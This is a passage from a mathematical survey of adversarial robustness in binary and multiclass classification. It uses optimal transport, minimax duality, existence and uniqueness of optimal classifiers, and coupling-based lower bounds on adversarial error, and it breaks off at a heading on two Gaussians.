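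In general, the classifier's reply to a committed attack depends only on the altered distributions ν₁ and ν₋₁. The attacker can therefore replace a plan with any maps that produce the same two distributions, and only the transport cost changes. The question of whether a map can do this at the lowest possible cost goes back to Gaspard Monge, who asked in the eighteenth century for the lowest-cost map from one distribution to another. Leonid Kantorovich extended the problem in the 1940s to allow plans. If the starting distribution has an atom, there may be no map at all, because a map can only take a point mass to another point mass (*Introduction to Optimal Transport Theory*, 2010).

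Pratelli (2007), in *On the equality between Monge's infimum and Kantorovich's minimum*, gave conditions under which the two problems have the same value. Selitskiy and Millard (2026), in *Stability of the Monge Map in Semi-Dual Optimal Transport*, state the theorem for complete separable metric spaces. It requires a source distribution with no atoms and a finite, continuous cost. Applying the theorem to each class shows that committed maps can come arbitrarily close to the lower value.

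Maps may still not reach the optimum. Replace the three points by vertical segments of length 1 in the plane, at horizontal positions −2, 0 and 2, with the same masses spread evenly along them. Suppose the attacker wants to spread the middle segment's data evenly over two segments at −1 and 1. The plan with the least movement sends half the data at each height straight left and half straight right. A map must send all the data at a given height to one side, so it can cover both segments evenly only if some data also moves up or down. The attacker can cut the middle segment into short pieces and move them alternately left and right, stretching each piece vertically. Shorter pieces reduce the vertical movement but never eliminate it.

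### Costs that lead to a map

For the squared Euclidean distance, Yann Brenier proved in 1991 that the optimal plan is a map. Selitskiy and Millard's version requires that the source distribution in ℝⁿ give no mass to sets of dimension n − 1 or less, so in the plane it can't put mass on a line segment. Any distribution with a density meets this condition. Under it, the map is unique, up to a set of mass zero, and is the gradient of a convex function.

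The game shows why. Let h be an optimal classifier and write φ(x) = max_z [ℓ(h(z)) − |x − z|²] for one of the classes. Expanding the square gives

φ(x) + |x|² = max_z [ℓ(h(z)) − |z|² + 2x·z].

For each z the bracket is linear in x, apart from a constant, so the maximum is a convex function of x. Convex functions are differentiable almost everywhere. Where φ is differentiable, a best destination z must satisfy

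z = x + ½∇φ(x),

because φ touches the function −|x − z|² + ℓ(h(z)) from above at x and so has the same slope there. This equation leaves only one possible z. Ties can therefore occur only on a set of volume zero, and a class with a density has no mass there. Every optimal committed attack is a best reply to h, so it must be this map, and it is unique.

Wilfrid Gangbo and Robert McCann extended Brenier's result to |x − z|^p with p > 1 and to other strictly convex functions of the displacement, assuming that the source distribution has a density (Jimenez and Santambrogio, 2011, *Optimal transportation for a quadratic cost with convex constraints and applications*). For p = 1, Monge's original cost, an optimal map still exists for distributions with densities, but this is harder to prove, and other plans may also be optimal. The slope of the distance gives the direction of a move but not its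 length, which is why the earlier example with cost 4|x − z| had an interval of best destinations.

### Hard budgets

This theory doesn't cover a hard budget. The cost is convex in the displacement, but it is constant inside the ball and infinite outside, so it is neither strictly convex nor continuous. Pratelli's theorem doesn't apply either, and the three segments show that its conclusion can fail even when the data has no atoms. With a budget of exactly 1, data from the middle segment can meet data from an outer segment only if both move horizontally. A map must send each point of the middle segment to one side, so at each height it can confuse the middle class with only one of the outer segments. A map therefore forces an error rate of at most ¼, while the plan that splits every middle point between the two sides forces ½.

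A slightly larger budget removes the difference. With a budget of 1.01, the attacker can cut the middle segment into ten pieces of length 0.1 and stretch each to twice its length. No point moves more than 0.1 vertically, so no move is longer than about 1.005, and the map forces an error rate of ½.

If the classes have densities, an optimal map can exist even under a hard budget. Jimenez and Santambrogio study a cost equal to the squared distance when the displacement lies in a closed convex set C and infinite otherwise. They prove that every optimal plan is a map if the source distribution has a density, some plan has finite cost, and the boundary of C has at most countably many flat parts. A Euclidean ball has no flat parts, and a polytope, such as the cube that limits the change to each pixel, has finitely many.

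To apply this, we take any optimal committed attack under the hard budget and keep its altered distributions. Among the plans that produce these distributions within the budget, we choose the one with the smallest average squared distance, which is a map by the theorem. The payoff is unchanged because the attacker incurs no penalty for moves within the budget and the classifier receives the same altered data. We use the squared distance only to select one of many equally good attacks.

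The proof works by swapping destinations. Suppose a plan splits x between y and y′. Because the class has a density, the plan also sends to the neighbourhood of y some data that starts slightly closer to y′ than x does. Swapping destinations between that data and the part of x that goes to y′ lowers the total squared distance. Convexity of C keeps the swapped moves within the budget, though the flat parts require extra work.

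Another way to find a map is to minimise the longest move. *The ∞-Wasserstein distance* (Champion, De Pascale and Juutinen, 2008) proves that some solutions of this problem are maps. *L^∞-optimal transport for a class of strictly quasiconvex cost functions* (Brizzi, De Pascale and Kausamo, 2021) extends the technique to further costs, again for source distributions with densities. If some plan keeps every move within the budget, so does a map that minimises the longest move.

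If the inputs lie on a line and their distribution has no atoms, some optimal attack is a map. Jimenez and Santambrogio show that the order-preserving map is optimal for every lower semicontinuous convex cost of the displacement, even one that takes infinite values, provided that some plan has finite cost. The attack on the interval around 0 is such a map.

### When no equilibrium exists

A *pure equilibrium* is a pair of one classifier and one attack map, each a best reply to the other. Pinot and colleagues prove that their penalised game has none if both labels occur throughout the input space. The game uses hard classifiers, each given by the sign of a continuous function. The attacker chooses a map that must stay within a budget below 1, and incurs a penalty of λ times either the mass moved or the average distance moved, with λ between 0 and 1.

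Suppose the inputs are uniform on [−½,½]. The label is +1 for 80% of the data in the right half and 20% of the data in the left half, and −1 for the rest. The attacker's budget is ½, and the penalty is 0.1 times the mass moved. If the classifier answers +1 on the right and −1 on the left, the attacker moves every correctly classified input across the middle, which raises the error rate from 0.2 to 1. The right half then contains only label −1 and the left half only label +1, so the classifier can swap its answers and make no errors. A constant classifier doesn't give an equilibrium either, because the attacker would move nothing and the classifier would do better by labelling each half correctly.

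The penalty matters for this result. Pinot and colleagues show that without it, there is an equilibrium for two bell-shaped classes on a line, in which the attacker shifts all the data towards the decision boundary by the full budget and the best boundary stays where it was.

They also conclude that the lower value is always strictly below the upper value. The lack of an equilibrium doesn't imply this by itself, because the two values can be equal even if no classifier or no attack attains them. The example does have a gap, because the best hard classifier is constant, with an error rate of ½, and no committed attack can guarantee an error rate above 0.47.

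García Trillos and colleagues, by contrast, prove that a saddle point exists, meaning a classifier and an altered distribution that are best replies to each other. They use the 0-1 loss for soft classifiers and require a cost that is symmetric, lower semicontinuous, coercive and zero when a point does not move. Both of Pinot and colleagues' penalties, combined with the hard budget, meet these conditions on a closed subset of Euclidean space. The two theorems are compatible because the players have different choices in each. García Trillos and colleagues allow any Borel soft classifier, and their attacker chooses whole distributions, which may require splitting the mass at a point.

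In the example, the saddle-point classifier gives the majority label in each half a probability of 0.55. An input with that label has an expected error of 0.45 if it stays and 0.55 if it crosses the middle, and the 0.1 penalty for moving makes the two equally good for the attacker. The attacker moves 37.5% of the majority-label data at each input by ½ into the other half. Every input then has equal amounts of both labels, so the classifier can't improve either. The error rate is 0.5, the average penalty is 0.03, and the payoff is 0.47.

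Letting the attacker use a plan while keeping the classifier hard would not produce an equilibrium here. The attacker gains 1 − λ by moving a correctly classified input across the boundary, so it strictly prefers to move all such data. A soft classifier can make the attacker indifferent, which is necessary for moving only part of the data to be a best reply.

The attacker also needs to split the data at some inputs, moving part of it and leaving the rest. A map that moves the label +1 data away from some inputs on the right leaves only label −1 there, which the classifier can exploit. A map can make the classes identical, but it has to move more data. One such map moves 37.5% of all the data, compared with 30% for the plan, and its payoff is 0.4625. Splitting is needed even though both classes have densities, because the penalty on the mass moved jumps from 0 to λ for even the smallest move.

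Other games need only one of the two changes to have an equilibrium. The two-point game with the 0-1 loss has an equilibrium with a soft classifier and a map, while the game with points at −2, 0 and 2 has one with a hard classifier and a split attack.

Pinot and colleagues infer from their theorem that an attack designed to work against every classifier is never optimal against a particular one. That conclusion doesn't hold for soft classifiers, because the committed attack at a saddle point is a best reply to the optimal classifier.

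### Smoothing the maximum

Ties also make a committed attack hard to compute. In the two-point game with the logistic loss, for instance, the optimal scores don't directly show how much data the attacker should move. Carlier and Sylvestre replace the pointwise maximum with a *softmax*, which removes the ties:

φᵢ^τ(x) = τ log ∫ exp([ℓᵢ(h(z)) − cᵢ(x,z)]/τ) dm(z).

Here m is a fixed probability measure that gives positive mass to every open set, and τ > 0 controls the smoothing. They write ε for τ. The softmax never exceeds the maximum, and for continuous costs it converges to the maximum as τ tends to 0.

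The softmax is the exact optimum for an attacker with an extra penalty. Let ρ be the distribution of destinations for an input x, and charge the attacker τ·KL(ρ|m) for it, in addition to the transport cost. With gᵢ(x,z) = ℓᵢ(h(z)) − cᵢ(x,z) as before,

∫ gᵢ(x,z) dρ(z) − τKL(ρ|m) = φᵢ^τ(x) − τKL(ρ|ρₓ),

where ρₓ has density exp([gᵢ(x,z) − φᵢ^τ(x)]/τ) with respect to m. The last divergence is zero only for ρ = ρₓ, so this is the unique best reply. For a finite continuous cost it sends some data from every input to every part of the space, and it favours destinations whose payoffs are within a few multiples of τ of the best.

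Carlier and Sylvestre prove that this smoothed game also has equal upper and lower values. The best reply is unique, so the best reply to an optimal h is also the optimal committed attack. One can therefore find an optimal h by gradient descent, if the losses are differentiable, and compute the committed attack from the formula.

If m gives mass ½ to each point, the optimal scores in the two-point game are ½/(1 + τ) at a and −½/(1 + τ) at b.

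| τ | Score at a | Share of each class moved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 43.8% | 0.459 |
| 0.1 | 0.455 | 38.8% | 0.471 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 37.9% | 0.474 |
| limit as τ → 0 | 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.474 |

Carlier and Sylvestre bound the difference between the original and the smoothed value by a constant times τ log(1/τ) for small τ. They assume that the costs are continuous and change at a bounded rate as the destination moves, and that the losses are convex and differentiable, with ℓ₁ strictly decreasing and ℓ₋₁ strictly increasing. Each loss must also grow without bound as the score becomes more wrong, and balls of small radius r must have m-mass at least a constant times r^δ, for some fixed δ. The logistic loss meets these assumptions, but the hinge loss and the hard budget do not.

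Under these assumptions, the optimal smoothed classifiers change at a bounded rate that doesn't depend on τ. Hence there is a constant L such that every destination within distance τ of the best one has a payoff at most Lτ below the maximum. These destinations have m-mass at least Cτ^δ for some constant C > 0, so the softmax is at least

maximum − Lτ − δτ log(1/τ) + τ log C.

For a uniform measure, δ is the dimension of the space. At τ = 0.01, the logarithmic term is about 0.05 on a circle but about 141 for CIFAR images, which have 3,072 pixel values, so the bound is useless for them. Carlier and Sylvestre restrict their experiments to one dimension because the softmax requires integration over the whole space.

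One of these experiments used the same circle, data, loss and 1,000-point grid as the comparison of the costs d^r, with the distance itself as the cost and τ set to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. As τ fell, the classifier became less smooth and more confident. The optimal attack took its singular form, which involves splitting mass, only at τ = 0.001.

The size of the extra penalty helps explain this. On a grid of N equally weighted points, sending an input to a single destination incurs a penalty of τ log N. For N = 1,000, the penalty is 0.69 at τ = 0.1, about the same as the logistic loss at a score of zero, but only 0.007 at τ = 0.001. The comparison of costs used τ = 0.01, so the smooth attacks in those runs don't show whether unsmoothed attacks would split mass.

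## What if the classifier is discontinuous, and does a best classifier exist?

The pointwise formula has so far relied on a continuous score, or at least on an upper semicontinuous loss. A hard classifier may provide neither. It answers +1 on some set A of inputs and −1 on the complement Aᶜ, so its 0-1 loss jumps at the edge of A. Under a hard budget ε, the attacker can make it err on an input x with label −1 exactly when the closed ball of radius ε around x meets A. These inputs form the *expansion* A^ε, and the adversarial risk is

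R_ε(A) = μ₋₁(A^ε) + μ₁((Aᶜ)^ε).

The expansion of A = (0,1] on the line is (−ε, 1 + ε], and its mass is easy to find. But the class measures are defined only on Borel sets, and some Borel sets have expansions that are not Borel.

### When the worst-case loss has no integral

Pydi and Jog construct such a set in three dimensions. They start with a Borel set S in the square [−ε,ε]² whose projection P onto the first axis, the set of all t for which some (t,s) lies in S, is not Borel. They then bend the square into half of a cylinder of radius ε by sending (t,s) to (t, s, √(ε² − s²)). Let A be the image of S. A point (t,0,0) on the cylinder's axis is at distance exactly ε from the points of the half-cylinder with the same first coordinate, and farther from all the others, so it belongs to A^ε exactly when t belongs to P. The intersection of A^ε with the axis is therefore a copy of P. Since this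 intersection would be Borel if A^ε were, A^ε is not Borel.

The remedy is to measure more sets. The *universal σ-algebra* contains a set E if, for every finite Borel measure ν, there are Borel sets B ⊆ E ⊆ B′, which may depend on ν, with ν(B) = ν(B′). The measure ν(E) is then defined as ν(B). In a complete separable metric space, projecting a Borel set of pairs (x,z) onto x always gives a set in the universal σ-algebra. The expansion A^ε is the projection of the pairs with z in A and d(x,z) ≤ ε, so R_ε(A) is defined for every Borel set A. The same argument covers any Borel loss, because the inputs from which the attacker can reach a loss above t are the expansion of the set where the loss is above t.

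The expansion of a universally measurable set is not always universally measurable, although *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) states that it is in ℝᵈ. The half-cylinder gives counterexamples, because some universally measurable sets in the square have shadows that are not universally measurable. The paper's proof uses the map (v,x) ↦ (v, x + v), where v ranges over the ball B of radius ε around 0, and takes the image of B × A to be B × A^ε. But if A contains only the origin, the image is only the set of pairs (v,v). It is safer to keep the classifier Borel and use the larger σ-algebra only for the risk.

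Pydi and Jog extend the definition of the risk in ℝᵈ to all Lebesgue-measurable sets, which are the sets that differ from a Borel set by volume zero. This works if the classes have densities, but can fail otherwise. For example, every subset of a line in the plane has zero area and is therefore Lebesgue measurable, but its length may be undefined. If a class is spread along that line, the probability it assigns to such a subset is also undefined.

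For classes with densities, they also show that open and closed balls give every classifier the same risk. The two expansions of A differ only in points at distance exactly ε from A. For any small r, moving a distance r/2 from such a point almost straight towards A leads to a new point, and the ball of radius r/4 around it lies entirely in the open-ball expansion. The set of points at distance exactly ε therefore has holes of comparable size at every small scale, so its volume is zero.

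### Exact and nearly exact attacks

Even when the risk is well defined, the attacker may have no map that attains it. Pydi and Jog prove that such a map exists for every Borel set A when the classifier is hard and the attacker has a hard budget. They use the same selection result as Meunier and colleagues, which gives near-optimal maps for any Borel loss. Since the 0-1 loss takes only the values 0 and 1, a map whose loss is within less than ½ of the supremum attains it.

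This argument can fail when the loss takes more than two values. Let the score be h(z) = 1 − z for 0 ≤ z < 1 and h(z) = 1 for z ≥ 1. The hinge loss for label +1 is then z for 0 ≤ z < 1 and 0 for z ≥ 1. An attacker who starts at 0.8 with a budget of 0.3 can get a loss of 0.99 by moving to 0.99, or 0.999 by moving to 0.999, but can never reach the supremum of 1. For losses like this, Pydi and Jog obtain maps whose expected loss is within δ of the supremum for every δ > 0. They obtain a map that attains the supremum only when the loss is upper semicontinuous. With a penalty, such a map may not exist even for the 0-1 loss, as in the earlier example where the loss was 0 at the boundary.

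Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, study attackers with open balls. The expansion of any set is then open, so they don't need the universal σ-algebra. They write the adversarial risk as the ordinary risk plus a *nonlocal perimeter*:

R_ε(A) = R(A) + ε·Per_ε(A), where ε·Per_ε(A) = μ₋₁(A^ε \ A) + μ₁((Aᶜ)^ε \ Aᶜ).

The last two terms count the data that the classifier gets right but the attacker can push across the boundary. For smooth densities and small ε, Per_ε(A) is close to the length of the boundary, weighted by the data density along it. Choosing a classifier then resembles the image-processing problem of fitting the data without drawing long edges.

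### Why the defender's problem is harder

An optimal committed attack exists because the set of plans is compact, but the set of classifiers is not. Suppose the two labels are equally common and both have the uniform distribution on [0,1]. Let the nth classifier predict one label on Aₙ, which consists of every other interval of length 2⁻ⁿ, and the other label elsewhere. Any two of the sets Aₙ differ on half of [0,1], so no subsequence converges. Without an attacker, every one of these classifiers is optimal, with an error rate of ½.

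With an attacker, stripes narrower than ε have an error rate of 1, because both answers are within reach of every input, while a constant classifier still has an error rate of ½. Awasthi and colleagues use this smoothing effect to prove that a best classifier exists. The expansion of a set is the union of the balls of radius ε around its points. They show that if one class has a density, any sequence of sets Aₙ has a subsequence whose expansions converge, up to a set of volume zero. The limit keeps enough of the structure of a union of balls that its boundary has volume zero.

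Suppose label −1 has a density. Choose Borel sets Aₙ whose risks approach the infimum, pass to the subsequence, and let A be the set of inputs that belong to infinitely many Aₙ. Then:

- A point of A^ε is within ε of a point of A, so it belongs to infinitely many of the expansions Aₙ^ε. Because the expansions converge, it belongs to all but finitely many of them, apart from a set of volume zero.
- A point of (Aᶜ)^ε is within ε of a point that belongs to only finitely many Aₙ, so it belongs to all but finitely many of the sets (Aₙᶜ)^ε.

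By Fatou's lemma, the points that belong to all but finitely many sets in a sequence have total mass at most the lower limit of the sets' masses. So R_ε(A) is at most the limit of R_ε(Aₙ), and A is optimal. A is also Borel, so this part of the argument doesn't need the faulty claim about expansions. The theorem holds for every norm on ℝᵈ. The earlier NeurIPS 2021 version of the paper omitted the requirement that one class have a density.

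Pydi and Jog manage without densities in ℝᵈ. They apply a theorem of Peter Huber and Volker Strassen from robust statistics, which requires the inequality

μ((A∪B)^ε) + μ((A∩B)^ε) ≤ μ(A^ε) + μ(B^ε).

It holds because the expansion of a union of two sets is the union of their expansions, and the expansion of their intersection lies inside the expansion of each set. In more general spaces where any two points have a midpoint, they prove that the upper and lower values agree but not that a best classifier exists.

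Adding the same inequality for the complements gives R_ε(A∪B) + R_ε(A∩B) ≤ R_ε(A) + R_ε(B). So if A and B are both optimal, their union and intersection are too. Bungert and colleagues prove that there is a smallest and a largest optimal classifier, in a suitable sense.

### A continuous best classifier

For penalised attacks with a continuous cost, Carlier and Sylvestre prove that some continuous score is optimal. They assume a compact space and convex losses, as in their duality theorem, and also that ℓ₁ never increases, ℓ₋₁ never decreases, and each grows without bound as the score becomes more wrong. The hinge and logistic losses meet these conditions.

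Take continuous scores hₙ whose adversarial risks approach the upper value. These scores may oscillate more and more, so they need not converge. But consider the attacker's best payoffs,

φᵢⁿ(x) = max_z [ℓᵢ(hₙ(z)) − cᵢ(x,z)].

If two inputs x and x′ move to the same destination, the losses are equal and only the costs differ. Let ω(r) be the largest possible change in either cost when its two arguments move by a total distance of at most r. The costs are continuous on a compact space, so ω(r) tends to 0 as r does. Comparing the two inputs destination by destination gives

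|φᵢⁿ(x) − φᵢⁿ(x′)| ≤ ω(d(x,x′)).

The bound is the same for every n, so the functions φᵢⁿ are *equicontinuous*. They are also uniformly bounded, because they are nonnegative, their integrals are bounded, and none varies by more than a fixed amount. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, a subsequence converges uniformly. Its limits φ₁ and φ₋₁ satisfy Σᵢ ∫ φᵢ dμᵢ = upper value.

It remains to find a score that produces these payoffs. For the attacker at x to get no more than φᵢ(x), the loss at each z must be at most

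ψᵢ(z) = min_x [φᵢ(x) + cᵢ(x,z)].

Capping the loss for label +1 gives a lower bound on the score, and capping it for label −1 gives an upper bound. With the hinge loss, these bounds are 1 − ψ₁(z) and ψ₋₁(z) − 1. Each hₙ lies between the bounds given by its own payoffs φᵢⁿ. The payoffs converge uniformly, so the limiting lower bound is nowhere above the limiting upper bound, and both are continuous. Every continuous score between them is optimal, including the lower bound itself.

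For example, let half of the data be at 0 with label −1 and half at 1 with label +1. With the hinge loss and the cost 4|x − z|, the adversarial risk is zero exactly when

4z − 3 ≤ h(z) ≤ 4z − 1 for every z in [0,1].

The score 4z − 2 from the earlier examples lies midway between the two lines. The score that jumps from −1 to 1 at z = ½ also fits between them, so a discontinuous score can be optimal, but a continuous one is enough.

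A *Lipschitz* function changes at a bounded rate. Carlier and Sylvestre show that some optimal score is Lipschitz if, for at least one label, the cost is Lipschitz and the loss is either the hinge loss or strictly monotone. The score is Lipschitz because ψᵢ changes no faster than the cost, and the inverse of the loss multiplies that rate by a bounded factor. For the hinge loss the factor is 1, so both lines in the example have slope 4, the cost per unit of distance. The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − i·t)², flattens as it reaches 0, and its inverse behaves like a square root there, so the proof shows only that some optimal score changes by at most a constant times the square root of the distance. None of these results restricts the class distributions, which may be finite training sets.

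### The best classifier under a hard budget

A hard budget can rule out a continuous optimum. Suppose inputs labeled −1 are uniform on [0, 0.4] and inputs labeled +1 are uniform on [0.6, 1], with a budget of 0.1 and the hinge loss. The score that equals −1 to the left of 0.5 and +1 from there on has zero adversarial risk, because the only input labeled −1 that can be moved to a score of +1 is 0.4, which has probability zero. A continuous score with zero risk would have to be at most −1 everywhere to the left of 0.5 and at least 1 everywhere to the right, which is impossible. Increasingly steep continuous ramps around 0.5 bring the risk as close to zero as desired. The equicontinuity argument doesn't apply because the cost jumps from 0 to infinity when a move exceeds the budget.

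García Trillos and colleagues therefore approximate the cost. They work with the 0-1 loss for soft classifiers and replace c by

cₙ(x,z) = min{ n, inf over x′,z′ of [c(x′,z′) + n·d(x,x′) + n·d(z,z′)] }.

Each cₙ is bounded and Lipschitz, and cₙ increases to c as n grows. For a hard budget in Euclidean space, cₙ is 0 up to distance ε and then rises by n per unit of distance until it reaches n. The attacker can gain at most 1 from a move, so with n = 100 it never benefits from moving further than ε + 0.01.

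For each cₙ, there are optimal guarantees gᵢⁿ(x). The guarantee gᵢⁿ(x) is a lower bound on the probability of the true label plus the attacker's penalty, wherever the attacker moves x. The classifier

fᵢⁿ(z) = max{ 0, sup_x [gᵢⁿ(x) − cₙ(x,z)] },

where x ranges over the support of class i, gives each label just enough probability to keep all the guarantees. As a supremum of continuous functions, fᵢⁿ is lower semicontinuous and therefore Borel. Along a subsequence, the averages of gᵢⁿ over every Borel set converge to those of an optimal guarantee for the original cost. The proposed optimal classifier is fᵢ(z) = lim sup fᵢⁿ(z), which is Borel as well. Since cₙ ≤ c, it satisfies

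fᵢ(z) + c(x,z) ≥ lim sup gᵢⁿ(x),

and the integral of the right side is at least the optimal value.

This proof doesn't rule out that the probabilities fᵢ(z) add up to more than 1, because the upper limits for different labels may come from different values of n. To repair this, one can first average the approximate solutions so that the guarantees converge at almost every input. One can then choose, at each z, a single limit point of the whole vector of probabilities, and the entries of this limit point add up to at most 1.

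A Borel optimal classifier therefore exists for any number of classes and any class distributions. If the training set is finite, no approximation is necessary, because the supremum over x is a maximum of finitely many Borel functions.

| Work | Attacker's ball | Setting | Optimal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pydi and Jog | closed | ℝᵈ, two classes | hard |
| Awasthi and colleagues | closed | ℝᵈ, two classes, at least one with a density | hard |
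| Bungert and colleagues | open | two classes | hard |
| García Trillos and colleagues | closed | any number of classes, bounded sequences have convergent subsequences | soft; also hard for two classes |

### Hard and soft optima

With two classes and a hard budget, the classifier gains nothing from soft answers. Let f(z) be the probability that a soft classifier gives to label +1, and let A_t be the set where f(z) ≥ t. For an input with label −1, the worst-case error is the largest value of f within reach. That value is also the share of thresholds t between 0 and 1 for which the attacker can reach A_t. The same holds for label +1 and the complements, so

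R_ε(f) = ∫₀¹ R_ε(A_t) dt.

If f is optimal, no A_t can have a lower risk than f, but the average risk of the A_t equals the risk of f. García Trillos and colleagues conclude that thresholding f at almost every t gives an optimal hard classifier. The hard budget is essential, since soft answers did help in the two-point game with a penalty.

The equivalence can also fail with three or more classes. Put three equally common classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1, and let the budget be 0.55. Any two of the three closed balls around the corners overlap, but no point lies in all three, because the centre of the triangle is about 0.577 from each corner. A hard classifier is correct under every attack on a corner only if it assigns that corner's label throughout the corner's ball. Because the balls overlap, it can do this for at most one corner, so its error rate is at least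 ⅔. A soft classifier can give probability ½ to each of the two labels where two balls overlap, and probability 1 to the correct label elsewhere in each ball. The correct label then has probability at least ½ under any attack, and the worst-case error rate is ½. No soft classifier does better, since the worst-case probabilities of the correct label at any two corners add up to at most 1.

### How far the best classifier is unique

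Some differences between optimal classifiers are harmless. If label −1 has the uniform distribution on [0,1], label +1 on [3,4], and the budget is ½, no altered input lands between 1.5 and 2.5, so the classifier can answer anything there. Natalie Frank introduced *uniqueness up to degeneracy* in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) to set such differences aside. Two optimal sets A₁ and A₂ are *equivalent up to degeneracy* if every Borel set that contains A₁∩A₂ and lies inside A₁∪A₂ is also optimal. The optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy if any two optimal sets are equivalent up to degeneracy.

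Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, gives the case of two equally common normal distributions on the line with the same variance. The optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means. With means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a boundary at 0 has an adversarial risk of 0.31 for ε = 0.5, 0.5 for ε = 1 and 0.69 for ε = 1.5. A constant classifier has a risk of 0.5 for every ε, so "always +1" and "always −1" are both optimal from ε = 1 onwards. They aren't equivalent up to degeneracy, because every set lies between them, including fine stripes with a risk of 1.

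At ε = 1 exactly, the boundary at 0 and the constant answers all minimize adversarial risk, but on unaltered data the boundary errs on 16% of inputs and a constant answer on 50%. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* points out more generally that choosing deliberately among optimal classifiers can reduce the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy.

In Frank and Niles-Weed's duality proof, the function α̂ gives the share of label +1 after an optimal committed attack. Frank shows that predicting +1 where α̂ > ½ and predicting +1 where α̂ ≥ ½ are both optimal. In the normal example with ε ≥ 1, the attacker can shift both classes so that they coincide. Then α̂ = ½ everywhere, so the first classifier always predicts −1 and the second always predicts +1.

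For some distributions, whether the optimum is unique doesn't depend on the value of ε > 0. With two normal distributions that have the same mean and different variances, the optimum is unique up to degeneracy for every ε. For another distribution in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, uniqueness fails for every ε > 0, even though the best classifier without an attacker is unique.

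On the line, one can search for all the optima with calculus. If the data has a density, every optimal classifier is equivalent up to degeneracy to one whose boundary points are more than 2ε apart. The attacks near different boundary points then don't interfere, and each point can be moved separately. If the answer changes from −1 to +1 at b and the classes have continuous densities ρ₋₁ and ρ₁, setting the derivative of the risk to zero gives

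ρ₁(b + ε) = ρ₋₁(b − ε).

This reduction fails in higher dimensions because some distributions have no optimal classifier with a sufficiently regular boundary. Frank leaves open how to find all the optimal classifiers in higher dimensions and under what general conditions they are unique.

A small attack budget ε can also break ties between classifiers that are equally good without an attacker. Suppose the two labels are equally likely throughout a region, so every way of classifying it has the same ordinary risk. Under attack, a decision boundary through the region exposes the data on both sides, which adds a risk of roughly ε times the boundary's length, weighted by the data density. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) proves, under regularity conditions, that as ε tends to 0, any sequence of optimal classifiers under attack has a subsequence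 that converges to a classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter among those that are optimal without an attacker.

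## What does the reduction say about error rates?

For two classes and a hard budget, the lowest possible error rate under attack is the solution of a matching problem that involves no classifier. Suppose both labels are equally common, and let p₁ and p₋₁ be the distributions of the inputs with label +1 and label −1. A *coupling* π is a joint distribution of pairs (x,x′) in which x follows p₁ and x′ follows p₋₁, so it matches all the data in one class with data in the other. Let D be the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the members of a pair lie more than 2ε apart:

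D = min_π π{ d(x,x′) > 2ε }.

Then

least adversarial error = ½(1 − D).

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved a general version of this formula in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*.

### Pairs and midpoints

Suppose x has label +1, x′ has label −1, and they are at most 2ε apart. In Euclidean space, the attacker can move both to their midpoint. The classifier gives only one answer there, so it errs on at least one of the two inputs. For any coupling, the error rate is therefore at least half the share of pairs that are this close. This bound is largest for the coupling with the most close pairs, where it equals ½(1 − D).

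To find a classifier that comes this close, Pydi and Jog use a theorem that Volker Strassen proved in 1965:

D = sup over closed sets A of { p₁(A) − p₋₁(A^{2ε}) },

where A^r is the set of points within distance r of A. The right side can't exceed D, because the label +1 data in A has at most p₋₁(A^{2ε}) of label −1 data within reach, and the rest of it must go into distant pairs. Strassen's theorem adds that nothing else prevents close pairs from forming.

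Now take a set A for which the difference is close to D, and let the classifier answer +1 on A^ε and −1 elsewhere. An input with label +1 that starts in A stays in A^ε under any attack, so the classifier gets it right. An input with label −1 can reach A^ε only if it starts in A^{2ε}. The adversarial error is therefore at most

½[1 − p₁(A)] + ½p₋₁(A^{2ε}),

which is close to ½(1 − D).

For a finite sample, Bhagoji and colleagues relate the formula to the König–Egerváry theorem on matchings in graphs. An edge joins two points with different labels if they are at most 2ε apart, and a matching is a set of edges with no common endpoint. By the theorem, the largest matching has as many edges as the smallest set of points that touches every edge. Suppose label +1 has data points at 0, 1 and 5, label −1 has data points at 1.5, 2 and 8, and ε = 0.5. The only edges run from 1 to 1.5 and from 1 to 2.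 A matching can use only one of them, so the least error is one point in six, which the classifier can achieve by accepting an error on the point at 1. With ε = 1, the points 0 and 1 both have edges to 1.5 and 2, so a matching can use two edges and the classifier must accept errors on two points.

The lower bound fails in a space without midpoints. Suppose all distinct inputs are at distance 1 from each other and ε = ½. Every pair is within 2ε, so D = 0 and the formula gives an error rate of ½, even though the attacker can't move any input. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid this by counting a pair as close when the attacker can move both inputs to some common point. Their version also covers attacks that can't be described by a distance, as long as the set of permitted destinations is closed and non-empty for every input and varies regularly with the input.

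### The worst pair of distributions

The *Bayes error* is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve when there is no attacker. For two equally common classes, it is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is the share of each distribution that does not overlap with the other. The formula for the least adversarial error reduces to this when ε = 0.

In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog prove that if every two points have a midpoint, D is the smallest total variation distance the attacker can achieve by moving each class within the budget. The least adversarial error is therefore the Bayes error of the worst pair of distributions within the budget. The attacker can build these two distributions from an optimal coupling by moving both points of each close pair to their midpoint and leaving the rest of the data in place. The altered distributions then share at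 least 1 − D of their mass. This is an optimal committed attack, and it may have to split the mass at a point, because a coupling can match one input with several others.

The same paper extends the formula to unequal class weights by leaving part of the larger class unmatched. The least adversarial error is then the largest mass of the rarer class that can be matched within 2ε, using each piece of the larger class at most once. If the rarer label makes up 20% of the data, this error is at most 0.2, the error rate of a classifier that always predicts the more common label. The extension needs a generalised version of Strassen's theorem, which Pydi and Jog prove by applying linear programming duality to finite distributions and then taking a limit.

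### Two Gaussians

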